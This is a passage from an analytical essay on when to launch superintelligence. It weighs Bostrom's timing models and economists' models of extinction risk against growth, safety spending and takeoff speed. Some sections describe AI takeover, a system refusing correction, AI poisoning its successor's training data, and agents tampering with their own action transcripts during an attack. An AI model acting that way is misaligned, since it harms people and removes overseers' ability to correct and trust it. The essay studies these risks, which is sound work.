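A better life after the launch has the opposite effect. If life becomes twice as good, an immediate launch is again optimal in the model at a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year. But if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, even an infinitely good future does not justify launching while the risk is above 34 per cent, because waiting improves the chance of reaching that future.

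Bostrom also allows for people who prefer a safe ordinary life to a gamble on a very long one. He notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. In his main version, the value of a life is proportional to its discounted, quality-adjusted length raised to the power of 0.74, so doubling that length multiplies the value by only 1.67.

Even with this adjustment, the optimal launch date in the model often comes while the risk is still high. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the optimal launch is after 8.4 years, when the risk is 21 per cent. A person with these preferences would refuse the coin toss but accept a 39 per cent chance of immediate death in return for a doubled life. Anyone who would turn that down is more cautious than the model assumes and should want a longer delay.

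### The old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date differs between people. A healthy 20-year-old can wait ten years for a safer system, but most 90-year-olds cannot. People in poverty or constant pain also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

Many ethical theories give extra weight to benefits for those who are worse off, a position called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this position favours launching superintelligence earlier, because the old and sick have less time left and the poor tend to die sooner.

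One can reasonably argue for the opposite conclusion. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. The young would then have the stronger claim, since a failed launch could deprive them of the full life that the old have already had. Bostrom replies that extra years seem unattractive only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

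The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but it does not show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to get more.

### Fast to AGI, then a pause

In the model so far, safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom expects progress to be much faster just after AGI becomes available, because researchers could then study the actual system and use it in their work. He calls this a "safety windfall".

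In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent a year for the following year, and more slowly after that. It nearly halves in those sixteen months. If the risk is 20 per cent today, the optimal pause in the model between having AGI and deploying it widely is 9.4 months, by which time the risk is about 9 per cent.

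If people could also bring AGI forward, the best policy in the model would be to skip the five years entirely and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that a ship should cross the open sea quickly and slow down near the dock.

The advice depends on the windfall, whose size Bostrom assumes, and on someone actually pausing. In this scenario, hurrying and then pausing leads to a launch at a risk of about 10 per cent, compared with 20 per cent without the pause.

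A pause may be hard to arrange. Bostrom notes that the leading AI developer is probably only a few months ahead, so rivals would soon catch up if it paused alone. A government could impose a longer pause, but that might push the work abroad or into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms might also improve during the pause, so AI would advance abruptly afterward. A temporary ban could also become permanent. For these reasons, Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

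In his models of safety testing, a flexible launch date also does better than a fixed one. In the same five-year scenario, but with the initial risk unknown, imperfect tests raise the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, so the tests only help if developers are willing to act on the results.

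### People who do not exist yet

Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing. The person-affecting view counts only the deaths. Bostrom acknowledges that his "Astronomical Waste" (2003) reached a very different conclusion from the impersonal view, on which even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. On that view, if trillions of people could live in the future, a small reduction in the risk matters more than the deaths during the delay.

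Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom summarises, weighs the risk from launching superintelligence against the risk that something else destroys humanity first. It does not count individual deaths during the wait, so the relevant yearly danger is much smaller than 1 in 40.

Suppose the risk from this other danger is 1 in 1,000 a year, and the risk from AI again starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. The best time to launch is then after 29 years, when the AI risk has fallen to about 1 per cent. With the same AI risk and safety progress, the best time in Bostrom's model is after 8.1 months.

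In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic asks what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. Suppose a medieval king had a potion with a 96 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 4 per cent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life. Under the go/no-go rule, he would have used it, and humanity would probably have ended.

Bostrom replied to his critics that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance" and that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible ethical position, so it is useful to know what it implies. He also argues that governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. For example, they spend much more on present amenities than on preventing climate change.

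The critic accepts that people care less about future generations, but says this is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out. Even modest concern changes the answer. In the 20 per cent example, someone willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations could wait almost eleven years, by which time the risk would be about 6 per cent. The person-affecting result is therefore a poor guide for anyone who gives some weight to the future.

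### What living people want

A person-affecting view can still give weight to the future, because people who exist now may care about it. In the same discussion, Jan Kulveit objects that Bostrom counts the length and quality of people's lives but leaves out many of their wishes. People want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand.

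Bostrom answers that concern for other living people can favor either an earlier or a later launch. A grandmother may want a later one for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for hers. He accepts that the wish for humanity to survive needs separate analysis, which he has not done.

It is unclear how strong this wish is. Another commenter cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the most straightforward way, did not consider extinction uniquely bad. But they could still consider it extremely bad, so the survey does not justify leaving the wish out.

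In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, a mathematician who has long written about AI risk, makes a similar objection and adds one about consent. He thinks most people would be appalled by the offer of a thousand-year life in return for even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

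Bostrom partly addresses this in his answer to Kulveit. He says one can work out how a decision affects people's interests without settling who should make it, just as a doctor can explain the risks of surgery and leave the choice to the patient. This defends the calculation, but it doesn't give an AI company permission to act on it, because a company that launched without asking would impose the risk of extinction on eight billion people, many of whom had refused it.

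Häggström also accuses Bostrom of preparing a "motte-and-bailey" defence, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that humanity should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows from certain assumptions. The paper gives this charge some support by presenting the surgery comparison as the appropriate one without repeating that it depends on a person-affecting view. When Kulveit predicted that people would use the paper this way, Bostrom called that plausible.

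But Häggström's own emphasis on a 95 per cent risk is somewhat selective. In Bostrom's basic timing model, launching immediately at that risk is best only if safety work makes no progress. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the model's optimal wait is more than 15 years.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

The surgery comparison assumes that the patient has no other treatment. If ordinary medicine or AI well short of superintelligence could slow ageing, people could reasonably wait much longer for a safe launch.

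In the basic model, the best delay depends heavily on the yearly death rate. In the 20 per cent example, halving that rate to 1 in 80 lengthens the best delay from 8.1 months to 6.6 years. Bostrom gives a more extreme case, in which people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then do them less harm than waiting 10 years does now.

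In Bostrom's later models, which include discounting and a safety windfall, the effect is often smaller. For example, in the scenario where AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 50 per cent, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI became available. Bostrom thinks such a sudden improvement is unlikely, because new treatments need trials and take time to reach the whole world. He expects any sudden change in death rates around the arrival of AGI to be an increase.

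But he treats better medicine as a variation on the model and does not estimate how likely it is in the coming decades. This is a serious gap because his argument depends on benefits that only superintelligence can provide. If large numbers of fast, human-level AI researchers could deliver most of the extra years, the remaining benefit of superintelligence would justify only a much smaller risk.

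### If extinction is nearly certain

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. According to Bostrom, they want a global treaty banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. The treaty would have no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

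Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds superintelligence. This shows that a ban has a downside, but his own model supports a long delay if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the risk. At a 99 per cent risk, the best choice in the model is never to launch if safety work makes no progress, and to wait 35.5 years if the risk falls by 1 per cent a year. With a 3 per cent discount rate, that wait becomes 97 years.

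Much of the practical disagreement is therefore about how large the risk is and how quickly research can reduce it. Bostrom assumes values for both in his tables. He adds that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with what people want, might not kill everyone, so people could tolerate a higher chance of misalignment than of extinction. This helps his case only if the survivors' lives would be worth living.

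### Launch dates and takeoff speed

Bostrom's model concerns when people should launch superintelligence. It offers no evidence about how quickly AI capabilities will grow, so someone could accept all his results and still expect a slow takeoff. The time until AGI is an input, which he sets at 0, 5, 10 or 20 years. He also treats the launch as a single event, though he acknowledges that the real transition may be gradual.

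The speed of takeoff affects how useful his advice is. A pause after AGI works only if developers can hold the system at that level while they study it. If takeoff lasts years, they might have time to study it even without a formal pause, but if it lasts days, they would have to deliberately stop the system's improvement almost immediately.

The model also assumes that death rates fall as soon as superintelligence arrives. If the treatments took another 20 years to develop, test and distribute, the highest acceptable risk in the go/no-go model with a 3 per cent discount rate would fall from 44 to 21 per cent. Even a very fast takeoff would not prevent such a delay if clinical trials and manufacturing remained slow.

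## Weighing the risk of extinction against economic growth

Superintelligence might also make people much richer, and economists have asked how much risk of extinction that would justify. They usually imagine a planner who decides for everyone and wants to maximise total well-being. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) lets the planner choose between ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year and AI that raises growth to 10 per cent or more but might kill everyone.

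Jones has two kinds of disaster in mind, according to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school. Someone might use AI to make a virus that kills everyone, or a superintelligence might wipe people out itself, perhaps without malice.

### How much extra wealth is worth

A thousand dollars matters more to a poor person than to a rich one because each further dollar adds less to a person's well-being, or utility. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. Jones (2025) remarks in lecture slides that people do not need a fourth flat-screen television.

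To compare wealth with survival, the planner also needs a value for a year of life. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, which is consistent with a worker wanting an extra $1,000 to accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that comes to $250,000 a year, about six times the $40,000 Jones uses for annual consumption.

Let death have a utility of 0 and a year of life at today's consumption a utility of 6. If *c* is future consumption as a multiple of today's, two common assumptions give the utility of a future year:

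- With logarithmic utility, it is 6 + ln *c*. Every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, so utility has no upper limit.
- With a relative risk aversion of 2, it is 7 − 1/*c*. However rich people become, a year of life never reaches 7.

Relative risk aversion measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as consumption rises. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar loses half its value if this measure is 1 (logarithmic utility) and three-quarters if it is 2.

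Suppose the planner can make everyone richer at once, with a probability *x* of killing them all. The gamble is worthwhile when (1 − *x*) times the new utility exceeds 6, so the highest acceptable risk is

1 − 6 / (new utility).

If consumption rises tenfold, logarithmic utility rises from 6 to 6 + 2.30 = 8.30. The highest acceptable risk of extinction is then 1 − 6/8.30, or 28 per cent. With a risk aversion of 2, utility rises only to 7 − 0.1 = 6.9, and the limit is 13 per cent.

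| Rise in consumption | Logarithmic utility | Highest acceptable risk | Utility with risk aversion of 2 | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6.69 | 10% | 6.5 | 8% |
| Tenfold | 8.30 | 28% | 6.9 | 13% |
| Hundredfold | 10.61 | 43% | 6.99 | 14% |
| Millionfold | 19.82 | 70% | just under 7 | 14% |

In the right-hand columns, people already have 6 of a possible 7 units. The planner would risk those 6 to gain at most 1 more, so no amount of wealth can justify a risk above one in seven.

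Most economists who estimate risk aversion get a figure above 1, which favours the stricter limits. But the estimates come from ordinary decisions, such as how much to save, and nobody has observed people choosing between a hundredfold rise in consumption and extinction. AI might also create goods that no amount of money can buy today, just as a king in 1500 could not have bought antibiotics. Such goods could improve people's lives more than extra units of what they already own, such as a fourth television.

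### Jones's results

In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance of ending the world each year it runs. The planner should keep it running until a year of life is worth 10 years' consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, so the risk eventually outweighs the benefit of further growth.

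With logarithmic utility, the planner stops after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached 33 per cent. With a risk aversion of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 per cent and the total risk has reached 4 per cent.

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the ratio is only 5. A year of life is already worth 6 years' consumption, so the planner never runs the AI. This result is sensitive to the value of a year of life. In a later paper Jones puts American consumption at $56,000 per person, which would make a year of life worth about 4.5 years' consumption. A planner with logarithmic utility would then run the AI for about five years, at a total risk of about 10 per cent. Jones calls the yearly risks "completely made up".

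Jones's second model doesn't require a guess at the risk. Instead, he calculates the highest risk that the planner would accept, assuming that the AI either kills everyone as soon as it starts or is safe forever. He also lets AI halve the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer life | Unlimited consumption at once | Unlimited consumption and longer life |
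|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a risk aversion of 2, unlimited consumption justifies an extinction risk of 7.1 per cent, about half the 14 per cent in the worked example. The figure is lower because consumption here grows by 2 per cent a year even without AI, so people would eventually get part of the gain anyway.

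The table also shows that the speed of growth matters little when utility has an upper limit. Replacing 10 per cent growth with instant, unlimited wealth raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9 to 7.1 per cent. A fast takeoff would therefore add little to the economic case for superintelligence unless it also brought medical benefits sooner.

### Why longer life changes the answer

Additional years of life don't lose value the way additional televisions do. Jones says longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both change how long people can expect to live. Bostrom's life-expectancy rule relies on the same comparison.

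Jones discounts future years by 1 per cent a year, in addition to the 1 per cent death rate. At these rates, an endless stream of equally good years is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. Even if consumption never changed, the planner would accept a risk of 1 − 50/67, or 25 per cent, for the longer life. Most of the 29 per cent in the table therefore comes from medicine.

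Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction, depending on whether AI lengthens life. With unlimited consumption and a risk aversion of 2, a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI does not lengthen life, because extinction destroys more of what the planner values. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent.

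The second result depends on how Jones treats population. He holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and the planner counts all the extra people. In another of his examples, where the same number of people are born each year and life expectancy doubles, the limit is 50 per cent. The 91 per cent figure should not persuade anyone who cares about future people but sees no value in maximising their number.

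### A planner who can refuse to build AI

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster.) They argue that growth would explode only if AI also took over major decisions, because human managers and officials would otherwise limit it. On this view, people would have to give up control to get the largest gains in wealth.

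After a takeover, people could die out because the AI had harmful goals from the start. Or it could begin with good goals, which turn out to be harmful as the world changes, and refuse to let anyone correct them. Growiec and Prettner write the total probability as

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

Here *p*₁ is the probability that such AI arrives, *p*₂ that it then takes over, *p*₃ that its goals are harmful from the start, and *p*₄ that it refuses correction. If each probability is one-half, the two terms are 12.5 and 6.25 per cent, which add up to about 19 per cent.

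If the planner does not build this AI, growth is 1.75 per cent a year. In the main case, AI would raise growth to 30 per cent, the discount rate is 3 per cent and relative risk aversion is 1.5. The planner then builds AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28 per cent. If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner builds AI only if extinction comes at least 196 years after the takeover. If the risk keeps rising as people get richer, the planner never builds AI. The highest risk of immediate extinction the planner accepts is 45 per cent with logarithmic utility and about 0.001 per cent with a risk aversion of 2.

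These limits are far stricter than Jones's when risk aversion is above 1, mainly because Growiec and Prettner assume that a person has zero utility at subsistence, the least anyone can survive on. Their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that amount. For an American who consumes $56,000 a year, subsistence would be little more than a dollar a year. A year of life would be worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's paper. People would therefore already be so close to the upper limit of utility that growth could add almost nothing.

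With Jones's value of life and the other inputs unchanged, the limit rises from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent. The same planner would accept certain extinction 63 years after the takeover, because a 3 per cent discount rate gives later generations little weight. Neither set of numbers is a good guide to how much risk people should accept.

Growiec and Prettner's results on paying for safety are more robust. With logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of all consumption, every year forever, to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure is still 80 per cent. These sacrifices are less extreme than they sound because consumption is growing by 30 per cent a year, so people left with an eighth of it are only about seven years behind where they would have been.

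However, this calculation assumes that the money would remove the whole risk. How much is worth spending also depends on what the spending achieves.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks what share of GDP should be spent on making AI safer. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than America's annual GDP per capita. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. He doesn't claim that this response was the best one.

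In his main case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone about ten years from now, and spending can reduce that risk by at most half. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the ten years, or about 1.6 years' GDP in all. This removes two-thirds of the removable risk and lowers the total from 1 to 0.67 per cent.

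That is an enormous amount to spend to reduce the risk of extinction by a third of a percentage point, but it would save about 27 million expected lives in a population of eight billion. The calculation also gives no weight to future people. Counting one future generation the size of the present population raises optimal spending to 29.5 per cent of GDP.

Jones then runs the model ten million times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from ranges he has chosen. The best level of spending averages 8.1 per cent of GDP. Spending at least 1 per cent, or about $850 per American a year, is best in 65 per cent of the runs, and spending nothing is best in 33 per cent. The planner spends nothing when even the first dollar does too little good, for example if the total risk is only 0.1 per cent or if money is one-fifth as effective as in the main case.

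The 65 per cent depends on Jones's ranges, so it is not the probability that such spending would be worthwhile. Nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research lowers the risk of extinction. If researchers already have all the money they can use well, there is no case for spending 1 per cent of GDP, however valuable human lives are. The model still gives a strong reason to find out how much the research would help, since even a small reduction in risk would be very valuable.

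### Whether a misaligned superintelligence would kill people

Jones, like Growiec and Prettner, mostly treats failure as extinction. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks what a misaligned superintelligence would gain by harming people. He imagines one that wants to make paperclips, needs zinc and gives no weight to human welfare. People own the zinc, so the superintelligence can either buy it or steal it.

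If governments can punish theft and find it worthwhile to do so, the superintelligence does better to buy what it wants than to steal it. If it is too strong to punish, people might still move to the territory of a rival that takes less. If they can't move, the superintelligence still has a reason to limit what it takes, like a dictator who wants to collect taxes for many years, because taking everything now would leave people with little reason or ability to produce more.

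Suppose a superintelligence could steal everything and get 100 tonnes of zinc this year and 10 tonnes in every later year, or tax people and get 40 tonnes every year. Compared with taxation, stealing gains it 60 tonnes this year but loses it 30 tonnes in every later year. In Thompson's model, taxation is better if the superintelligence values next year's zinc at least two-thirds as much as this year's. He thinks a machine with no natural lifespan would be patient enough to prefer taxation. He therefore warns that designing AI to care only about the short term, which some safety researchers favour, could make a powerful system more likely to steal.

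In Thompson's bleakest case, a superintelligence deals with people only once. People could refuse to produce more than they need unless it paid in advance, and a sufficiently patient system would then pay, because it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined.

All of this depends on people producing something that the superintelligence would need more resources to get without them. Thompson replies that even if it were better than people at mining zinc, it would have more valuable things to do with its computing power. But it might build simple mining robots that needed little of that power. People also need land and energy to live, and these may be worth more to the superintelligence than their work. Farmers stopped keeping most of their working horses once tractors became cheaper, even though the horses could still pull a plough.

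Patience could make a superintelligence more dangerous if robots will soon replace human workers, because it would have little future tax revenue to protect and more to gain from clearing the land. Thompson suggests that people could pay a self-sufficient system to limit the harm it does, but it is hard to see what they could offer. His argument is most convincing early in takeoff, while machines still need people to run mines and power stations.

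If he is even partly right, this strengthens Bostrom's point that people can tolerate more risk of misalignment than of extinction. In the example with a tenfold rise in consumption and a risk aversion of 2, the limit on extinction risk was 13 per cent. If half of all misaligned systems would tax people down to half of today's consumption instead of killing them, the limit on misalignment risk would be about 20 per cent.

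### Uncertain odds, unequal gains and no planner

A planner who is unsure of the risk of extinction can use its average, so a risk that is equally likely to be 1 or 25 per cent can be treated as 13 per cent. But experts disagree far more than this. Growiec and Prettner list estimates from less than 0.01 per cent (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to more than 95 per cent (Yudkowsky). Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median answer was 5 or 10 per cent depending on the question. With a risk aversion of 2, even a 5 per cent risk is slightly too high to accept for 10 per cent growth alone, but both risks are well below the limit if AI also doubles life expectancy.

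The planner could also wait for better evidence or safer systems. Suppose again that AI would raise consumption tenfold, with a risk aversion of 2, and that the planner discounts future years by 2 per cent. If the risk is 10 per cent, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk below 9.94 per cent. Such a small reduction is enough because the gamble is only slightly better than life today, so delaying it loses little. Tom Houlden (2024) adds pauses to Jones's model in a forum post also called *'The AI Dilemma'*. He later found an error in his code, and in the corrected version pausing is better in some cases where it was not in the original.

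The calculations so far also assume that everyone gets richer together. Suppose instead that one person in ten becomes a hundred times richer and the rest gain nothing. Average consumption still rises more than tenfold, but with a risk aversion of 2 the highest acceptable risk falls from 13 to 1.6 per cent.

Gains for the poor would justify more risk. On the same curve, a tenfold rise in consumption justifies a 26 per cent risk for someone who consumes half the American average. But the curve fails for the very poor, because it gives life a value of zero at a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year on Jones's figure, and a negative value below that. Very many people live on less and plainly want to go on living, so results based on American incomes can't simply be applied to the whole world.

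Finally, no such planner exists, and Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the decision instead. They suspect that these people are unusually willing to take risks. Jones likewise wonders in his slides whether entrepreneurs are "not very risk averse". An executive with logarithmic utility would accept a 28 per cent risk of extinction for a tenfold rise in consumption, more than twice the risk that a person with a risk aversion of 2 would accept.

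Jones concludes that the outcome without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient, because so much of the social cost would fall on outsiders. Inefficient here means that another arrangement could make some people better off and nobody worse off. He asks whether governments should tax the chips that AI companies use and spend the money on safety research.

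## Social costs short of extinction, and whether they would stop the work

Premise 3 is that work on superintelligence will continue despite its social costs. Many of these costs fall well short of extinction. AI might put people out of work, help criminals break into hospital computers, or keep an unpopular government in power. Several of these costs rise with the speed of takeoff, so a forecast of a fast takeoff affects whether superintelligence seems worth building.

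### Costs that rise with speed

Chan and colleagues describe three ways an intelligence explosion would make advanced AI more dangerous. Society would have less time to adapt, people would oversee AI research less closely, and whoever was ahead could escape the usual checks on their power.

Adapting is hardest when a threat can spread by itself and the defence cannot. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself, whereas someone has to make, ship and inject every dose of a vaccine. Suppose AI cuts the time to design either one from a year to a week, while making and distributing the vaccine still takes nine months. The attacker becomes about 50 times as fast, but the defender becomes only about twice as fast, going from 21 months to just over nine. In cybersecurity both sides' work is mostly digital, so defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

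People also need time to make decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in a single decade. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been very different and much riskier. AI advisers might help, but leaders would still have to understand the advice and agree on it, and parliaments and courts keep to their own timetables. The paper does not claim that rapid progress would be worse overall than slow progress.

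Oversight weakens as people hand over more of the research. Chan and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. People who stop doing the work may lose the skill to notice mistakes in it. A misaligned system might also "poison" its successor, for example by adding subtly bad examples to its training data. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own actions, which investigators need to work out what happened.

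Faster AI progress could weaken checks on power by making a lead worth more. At ten times today's pace, a country six months ahead of its rivals would have a lead equal to five years of progress at today's pace, which might be enough to break into any rival's military networks. Rivals who see this coming have a reason to threaten or attack first. Automation could also remove an older safeguard inside each country. A would-be dictator today needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and they sometimes refuse.

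Some of this danger doesn't depend on speed or on superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, notes that AI can already support mass surveillance and the manipulation of opinion. A slow takeoff wouldn't remove that problem, but it would give voters and judges longer to respond. Chan and colleagues also accept that the harms of an explosion may be smaller than they fear. Competitors might copy advances quickly enough to keep anyone from dominating, and slow experiments and supply chains might delay the new technologies.

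### Jobs and electricity

Machines can take over a task very quickly. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits to over 80 per cent between January 2025 and May 2026. Programmers can move to directing and checking the work, so this rise does not imply an equal loss of jobs, but workers in other occupations may have no similar work to move to.

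The speed of the change strongly affects how many people it hurts. Suppose a million people work in an occupation, with careers of 40 years and equal numbers at every stage, so 25,000 retire each year. If AI gradually halves the need for them over 20 years, retirements account for the entire reduction, although young people can no longer enter the occupation. If AI halves the need within two years, the occupation shrinks by the same amount, but only 50,000 people retire in that time and 450,000 lose their jobs.

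Electricity use, by contrast, depends on how many chips companies run. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power available for running AI systems grows by about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, it would grow almost sixteenfold in three years. Even if chips became twice as efficient in that time, they would use nearly eight times as much electricity. Power stations and transmission lines often take longer than three years to build, so prices could rise in the meantime for households that never use AI.

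But a fast takeoff might not need much more electricity. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion in the near term would most likely come from better software on existing chips. Electricity use would then rise mainly afterwards, if companies built more data centres to use the new systems.

### What a fast takeoff does to the balance

If a faster takeoff raises most of the social costs, evidence for a fast takeoff is also evidence that superintelligence is less likely to be worth them. Someone who argues both that takeoff will be fast and that superintelligence is worth its costs has to show that the benefits rise with speed too.

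Developing AI sooner would have some benefits. Earlier cures would save people who would otherwise die waiting for them. Chan and colleagues point out that defences could also arrive sooner, since AI systems can find and repair software flaws and help with safety research.

Suppose superintelligence brings benefits worth 100 whenever it arrives, and people discount the future by 3 per cent a year. The benefits are worth 55 today if a slow takeoff brings them in 20 years, and 97 if a fast takeoff brings them in one. If the slow takeoff also does harm worth 40 today, its net value is 15, so the fast takeoff is better as long as its own harm is below 82. If that harm exceeds 97, the fast takeoff does more harm than good.

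The numbers are invented, but in this example higher social costs weaken the case for superintelligence without necessarily defeating it, since the harm has to double before speed becomes a disadvantage. The calculation is too optimistic, though, because it treats benefits and harms as independent, when an early harm can prevent later benefits. For example, a small group that used the first superintelligence to seize power permanently might keep the cures for itself.

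### Why the work can continue at a net loss

Even if everyone agreed that a project did more harm than good, its developer might still go ahead. Suppose a project is worth 100 to its developer and nothing to anyone else, and causes 150 in expected harm, of which the developer bears 3. The developer gains 97, and society as a whole loses 50. A company's decision to build superintelligence is therefore poor evidence that the benefits exceed the harm.

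It isn't evidence of the opposite either. If the same project were worth 60 to other people, society would gain 10, but the developer would make the same decision because it depends only on the 100 and the 3.

Courts could reduce the gap by making the developer pay for the harm. The developer would stop once it expected to pay more than the 100 it stands to gain, which is two-thirds of the expected harm of 150. But it cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose the expected harm comes from a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that does 150,000 of harm, and the developer's assets are worth 5,000. The disaster would bankrupt the developer, but that risk adds only 5 to its expected costs, so it still expects to gain 95 by going ahead.

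Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but he also wants regulation, because he does not think liability alone can ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him on this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees, adding that the incentives "do not line up".

### Vinge's claim about competition

Competition makes stopping harder even for a developer who cares about everyone. Suppose the developer in the example treats the whole 150 of harm as its own loss. If nobody else can build the system, it stops, because the harm is greater than the 100 it would gain. But if a rival is certain to build the same system, the harm will happen anyway, so the developer can win the 100 without adding to the harm. If every developer reasons this way, one of them will build the system, even though society would be 50 better off if they all stopped.

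The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made a similar claim about technology in general in 1993, in a passage Noah Smith quotes on his blog, Noahpinion. Vinge thought that if the Singularity (the upheaval that would follow the creation of machines smarter than people) can happen, it will. He thought the work would go on even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it, because each advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first.

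History does not support this as a general rule. Biologists cloned a sheep in 1996, and many countries have since banned the reproductive cloning of people. Nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person. Under a 1987 treaty, governments also phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

However, restraint was relatively easy in these cases. A cloned child gives a country no advantage over its rivals, and manufacturers found substitutes for the chemicals. Biological weapons are a closer comparison because they might help win a war. The United States ended its programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them, then secretly expanded its own programme, which was easier because the treaty had no inspections. Vinge's reasoning fits the Soviet decision but not the American one, although the United States gave up relatively little because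 it had nuclear weapons.

Superintelligence would offer a much larger advantage than any of these technologies, which supports Vinge's argument. But training the most capable AI systems takes huge data centres full of scarce chips, and inspectors can find a data centre more easily than a small biology laboratory. Chan and colleagues want governments to oversee such data centres and prepare ways to verify agreements on the pace of AI. Oversight and verification may become harder if better algorithms let developers do the same work with fewer chips.

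### Whether China would take the lead

Today, people who share Vinge's view usually argue that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would carry on and overtake them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American ones so closely. They train on the outputs of American models, use techniques that American companies have already shown to work, and pick up ideas that leak out.

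If American companies kept each new model private for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap between them might hardly change. The delay would give testers more time, but it would not slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies.

Limits on computing power would slow that growth and shrink the United States' lead. The lead would shrink less than the cut in computing power might suggest, because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that effective computing power for training, which includes gains from better algorithms, grows more than tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer that gave up half its effective computing power would fall back by less than four months. That is still more than half of a six- or seven-month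 lead, and it doesn't include the further delay from having fewer chips for research experiments.

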